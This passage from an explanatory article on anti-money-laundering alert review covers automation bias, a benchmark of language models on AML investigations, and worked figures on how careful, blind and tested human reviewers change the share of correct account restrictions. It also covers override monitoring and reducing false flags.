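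Both studies measure fairness between groups, which is easier to observe than whether each decision was right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) uses hiring to illustrate the difficulty. A provider may have built its system around one statistical definition of fairness, while the overseer must respect EU non-discrimination law, which depends heavily on context and judges' views. If people can't agree on the correct outcome, it is hard to show that the software improperly swayed the overseer. Whether Rahman laundered money is a question of fact, but the bank usually never finds out the answer.

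### Could AI do the reviewing?

If people review badly, a bank may be tempted to give the job to a language model. Bretton AI, a company that sells AI services to banks, tested 14 leading models on 79 first-line investigations, the kind in which an analyst decides whether to close an alert or pass it up. Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, reports these results for the top five:

| Model | Investigations passed |
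|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 43% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33% |

To pass, a model had to make the correct decision and write an accurate record that the bank could defend. The models' decisions matched those of human analysts in 65% of attempts, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for the record. In 37% of attempts, the model reached the analysts' decision but documented it inadequately. That is a serious fault if the next person in the process relies on the record, as the analyst in Rahman's case relied on a summary that said Rahman hadn't explained her money.

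On complex cases with ten or more counterparties, the average pass rate was 13%, and every model failed 24 of the 79 cases. For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of the wrong decisions were errors of judgement rather than data, so a model could identify the warning signs and still draw the wrong conclusion. Eight models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless activity, which might suit an innocent customer but not a bank that fears penalties.

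The benchmark treats the analysts' decisions as the standard, so it can't show whether the analysts were right. If they were wrong in 10% of cases, a perfect model would match them in only 90%. The 65% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two analysts agree. The models would be close to human consistency if analysts agree on 70% of such cases, but far behind if they agree on 95%.

The models also had to decide whether to escalate an alert, not whether to restrict a customer. A wrongly escalated alert doesn't affect the customer if the investigator then closes it. Randall concludes that people still need to be involved. The results are a good reason not to let these models handle alerts without human review, but they don't show whether a person who reads a model's persuasive record will notice that its conclusion is wrong.

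### How much difference a good reviewer makes

The invented bank from the first section shows what is at stake. Its software flags 900 launderers and 9,990 innocent customers. Suppose again that the bank restricts everyone whose flag the reviewer upholds:

| Reviewer | Launderers restricted | Innocent customers restricted | Share of restrictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds everything | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
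| Clears 5% of each kind | 855 | about 9,491 | 8% |
| Clears 80% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones | 810 | 1,998 | 29% |
| Clears 74% of each kind at random | about 232 | about 2,576 | 8% |

The reviewer in the third row leaves 2,808 restrictions, of which 29% are right, up from 8%. Most of the people restricted are still innocent. The reviewer who clears 5% of both rightly and wrongly restricted customers spares about 500 innocent people, but the remaining restrictions are no more accurate than before.

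A simple formula explains why. The odds that a flag is right are the number of right flags divided by the number of wrong ones, which is 900 ÷ 9,990, or about 0.09. After review they become:

new odds = old odds × (share of right flags upheld ÷ share of wrong flags upheld)

The careful reviewer upholds 90% of the right flags and 20% of the wrong ones, which multiplies the odds that a restriction is right by 4.5. The reviewer who clears 5% of both right and wrong flags leaves those odds unchanged. For half of all restrictions to be right, reviewers would have to multiply the odds by about 11, for example by upholding 90% of the right flags and only 8% of the wrong ones.

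The last row illustrates the earlier warning about override rates. The reviewer in that row clears about 8,080 flags, as many as the careful reviewer, but releases 668 launderers instead of 90.

If regulators punish missed launderers and nobody counts the innocent people who stay restricted, a bank may still prefer the reviewer who clears only 5% of each group. The careful reviewer clears 90 launderers, twice as many as the other reviewer, but also clears 7,992 innocent people. That is about 89 innocent people for every launderer, compared with 11 for the other reviewer.

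If each flag took an hour to review, the bank would need 10,890 hours a year, or fewer than seven full-time posts at 1,650 hours each. A real bank's workload is heavier, because it gets repeated alerts about the same customers and many alerts that it never considers acting on. But it can reserve the full hour for cases in which somebody proposes to take away a customer's money.

### A second reviewer who can't see the first decision

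A bank can improve a weak review by adding a blind second review, in which another person sees the evidence but not the score or the first reviewer's conclusion. The bank restricts the customer only if both reviewers independently support the restriction. Hiding the first conclusion matters because a colleague's decision can sway a reviewer just as a computer's can.

If the second reviewer is as good as the careful one and makes unrelated mistakes, the number of wrongly restricted customers falls from 1,998 to about 400, and the number of restricted launderers falls from 810 to 729. About 65% of the restrictions are then right. The second reviewer reads only 2,808 files, because the first has already cleared the rest.

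Real reviewers' mistakes are correlated because the reviewers read the same files. Suppose the file is misleading in half of the 1,998 cases, so that any reasonable reader would uphold the flag. The second reviewer then clears customers only among the other 999 cases, and clears 80% of those. About 1,199 innocent customers stay restricted, and the share of right decisions is 38% instead of 65%.

Rahman's file is misleading, so one phone call would help her more than a second reviewer would. Blind review is better suited to cases where the first reviewer missed or misjudged evidence in the file, such as a date of birth that rules out a sanctions match.

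A bank can test for itself whether a second review prevents wrong closures. It could send a random half of its proposed closures to a second reviewer for six months, ask for documents in a sample of cases from both halves, and compare how many closures turn out to be wrong.

### Test cases with known answers

A bank can use seeded test cases to tell careful reviewers from those who decide at random. It mixes files whose correct decision it already knows into the normal queue, without telling the analysts which they are, and counts how many they get right.

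Rahman's case would make a good test case. The bank could change her name and present the file as it stood on the morning of the freeze. If an analyst asks about the 60,000 euros, a colleague plays the customer and sends a copy of the will. The test then measures whether the analyst asks before freezing the account and whether the final decision is right.

The queue also has to include guilty customers, or an analyst could get a perfect score by clearing everyone. These cases would be especially useful in sanctions screening, where real matches are so rare that analysts get almost no practice recognising them.

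A small test gives only a rough estimate of an individual analyst's accuracy. An analyst who correctly clears 16 of 20 innocent test customers may have a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. If the analyst clears 80 of 100, the range is roughly 71% to 87%. Most banks would have a useful figure for a team well before they had one for each analyst.

Test cases also tend to be too easy, because the cases where a bank knows the answer, such as when a customer produced convincing documents or a court convicted somebody, are clearer than the doubtful ones. The scores will therefore overstate the reviewers' accuracy somewhat. The bank must also make sure that a test never triggers a real report, and that reviewers don't learn to recognise the test files by their age or neatness. Still, of the remedies for weak review, testing is the only one that directly estimates both shares in the formula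 above.

### Monitoring overrides

In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Joint Research Centre's team recommends monitoring the decisions in which people overrule the AI, because overrides can introduce the reviewer's own bias. It also proposes giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and guidelines on when to override. Both ideas fit AML work well, because analysts otherwise get little feedback.

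The overall override rate isn't enough to show whether human review prevents wrong restrictions, as the random reviewer shows, and it can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose half of the 9,990 innocent customers have foreign-sounding surnames. A reviewer who clears 75% of this group and 85% of the others still clears 80% overall and leaves 1,998 people restricted. Of these, 1,249 have foreign-sounding surnames and 749 don't, so an innocent customer with a foreign-sounding surname is 67% more likely to lose access to money.

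A bank that compares release rates between groups can find a gap but not its cause, because the groups may have behaved differently. Test cases can help here too, if the bank gives analysts files that are identical except for the surname and compares the decisions. If analysts freeze 30% of accounts under one set of names and 20% under another, the gap could be chance with 100 files in each set, but with 300 in each the names probably made the difference. This method also avoids sorting real customers by presumed origin, which could raise problems under data protection law.

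To keep analysts from treating this feedback as a target for how often to disagree with the system, the bank could show them specific decisions that later proved wrong. The examples would include both customers wrongly restricted and customers wrongly cleared, each with the document or payment that settled the case.

### Fewer wrong flags

A bank can also protect innocent customers by flagging fewer of them. If it halves its wrong flags to 4,995 and still catches 900 launderers, the careful reviewer leaves 999 innocent customers restricted instead of 1,998, and 45% of the restrictions are correct. The reviewer who clears 5% of both innocent customers and launderers leaves about 4,745 innocent customers restricted instead of 9,491. Better flagging helps customers even when the review is poor, unlike a policy that depends on analysts' judgement.

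Raising the threshold is the easiest way to reduce flags, but it usually means catching fewer launderers. If the bank's recall fell from 90% to 80%, another 100 launderers would go unflagged and never reach a reviewer. Better information avoids some of this trade-off. A bank could let customers announce a large incoming payment in its app and attach the paperwork, so that the model would have the details of an inheritance before the money moved. Launderers would forge documents, so the bank would still have to check a sample.

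Banks also have to consider how regulators will react. According to Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance*, the Bank of America settlement has alerted compliance officers to the danger of operating without empowered investigators and proper oversight of monitoring technology. Empowered investigators could also help innocent customers if the bank lets them release money as well as escalate cases. A bank that sees the penalty only as punishment for missed reports is more likely to lower its thresholds and flag more people.

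In the Dutch audit, cash-heavy restaurants heard little from their banks while mosques had to explain domestic transfers, so banks could probably drop some checks without missing many launderers. From July 2027, Dutch banks will have to report only suspicious transactions instead of all unusual ones, which should make restraint easier. But the Dutch intelligence unit doesn't expect banks to send fewer of the reports based on their own judgement, because their compliance departments are already large and the banks are risk-averse.
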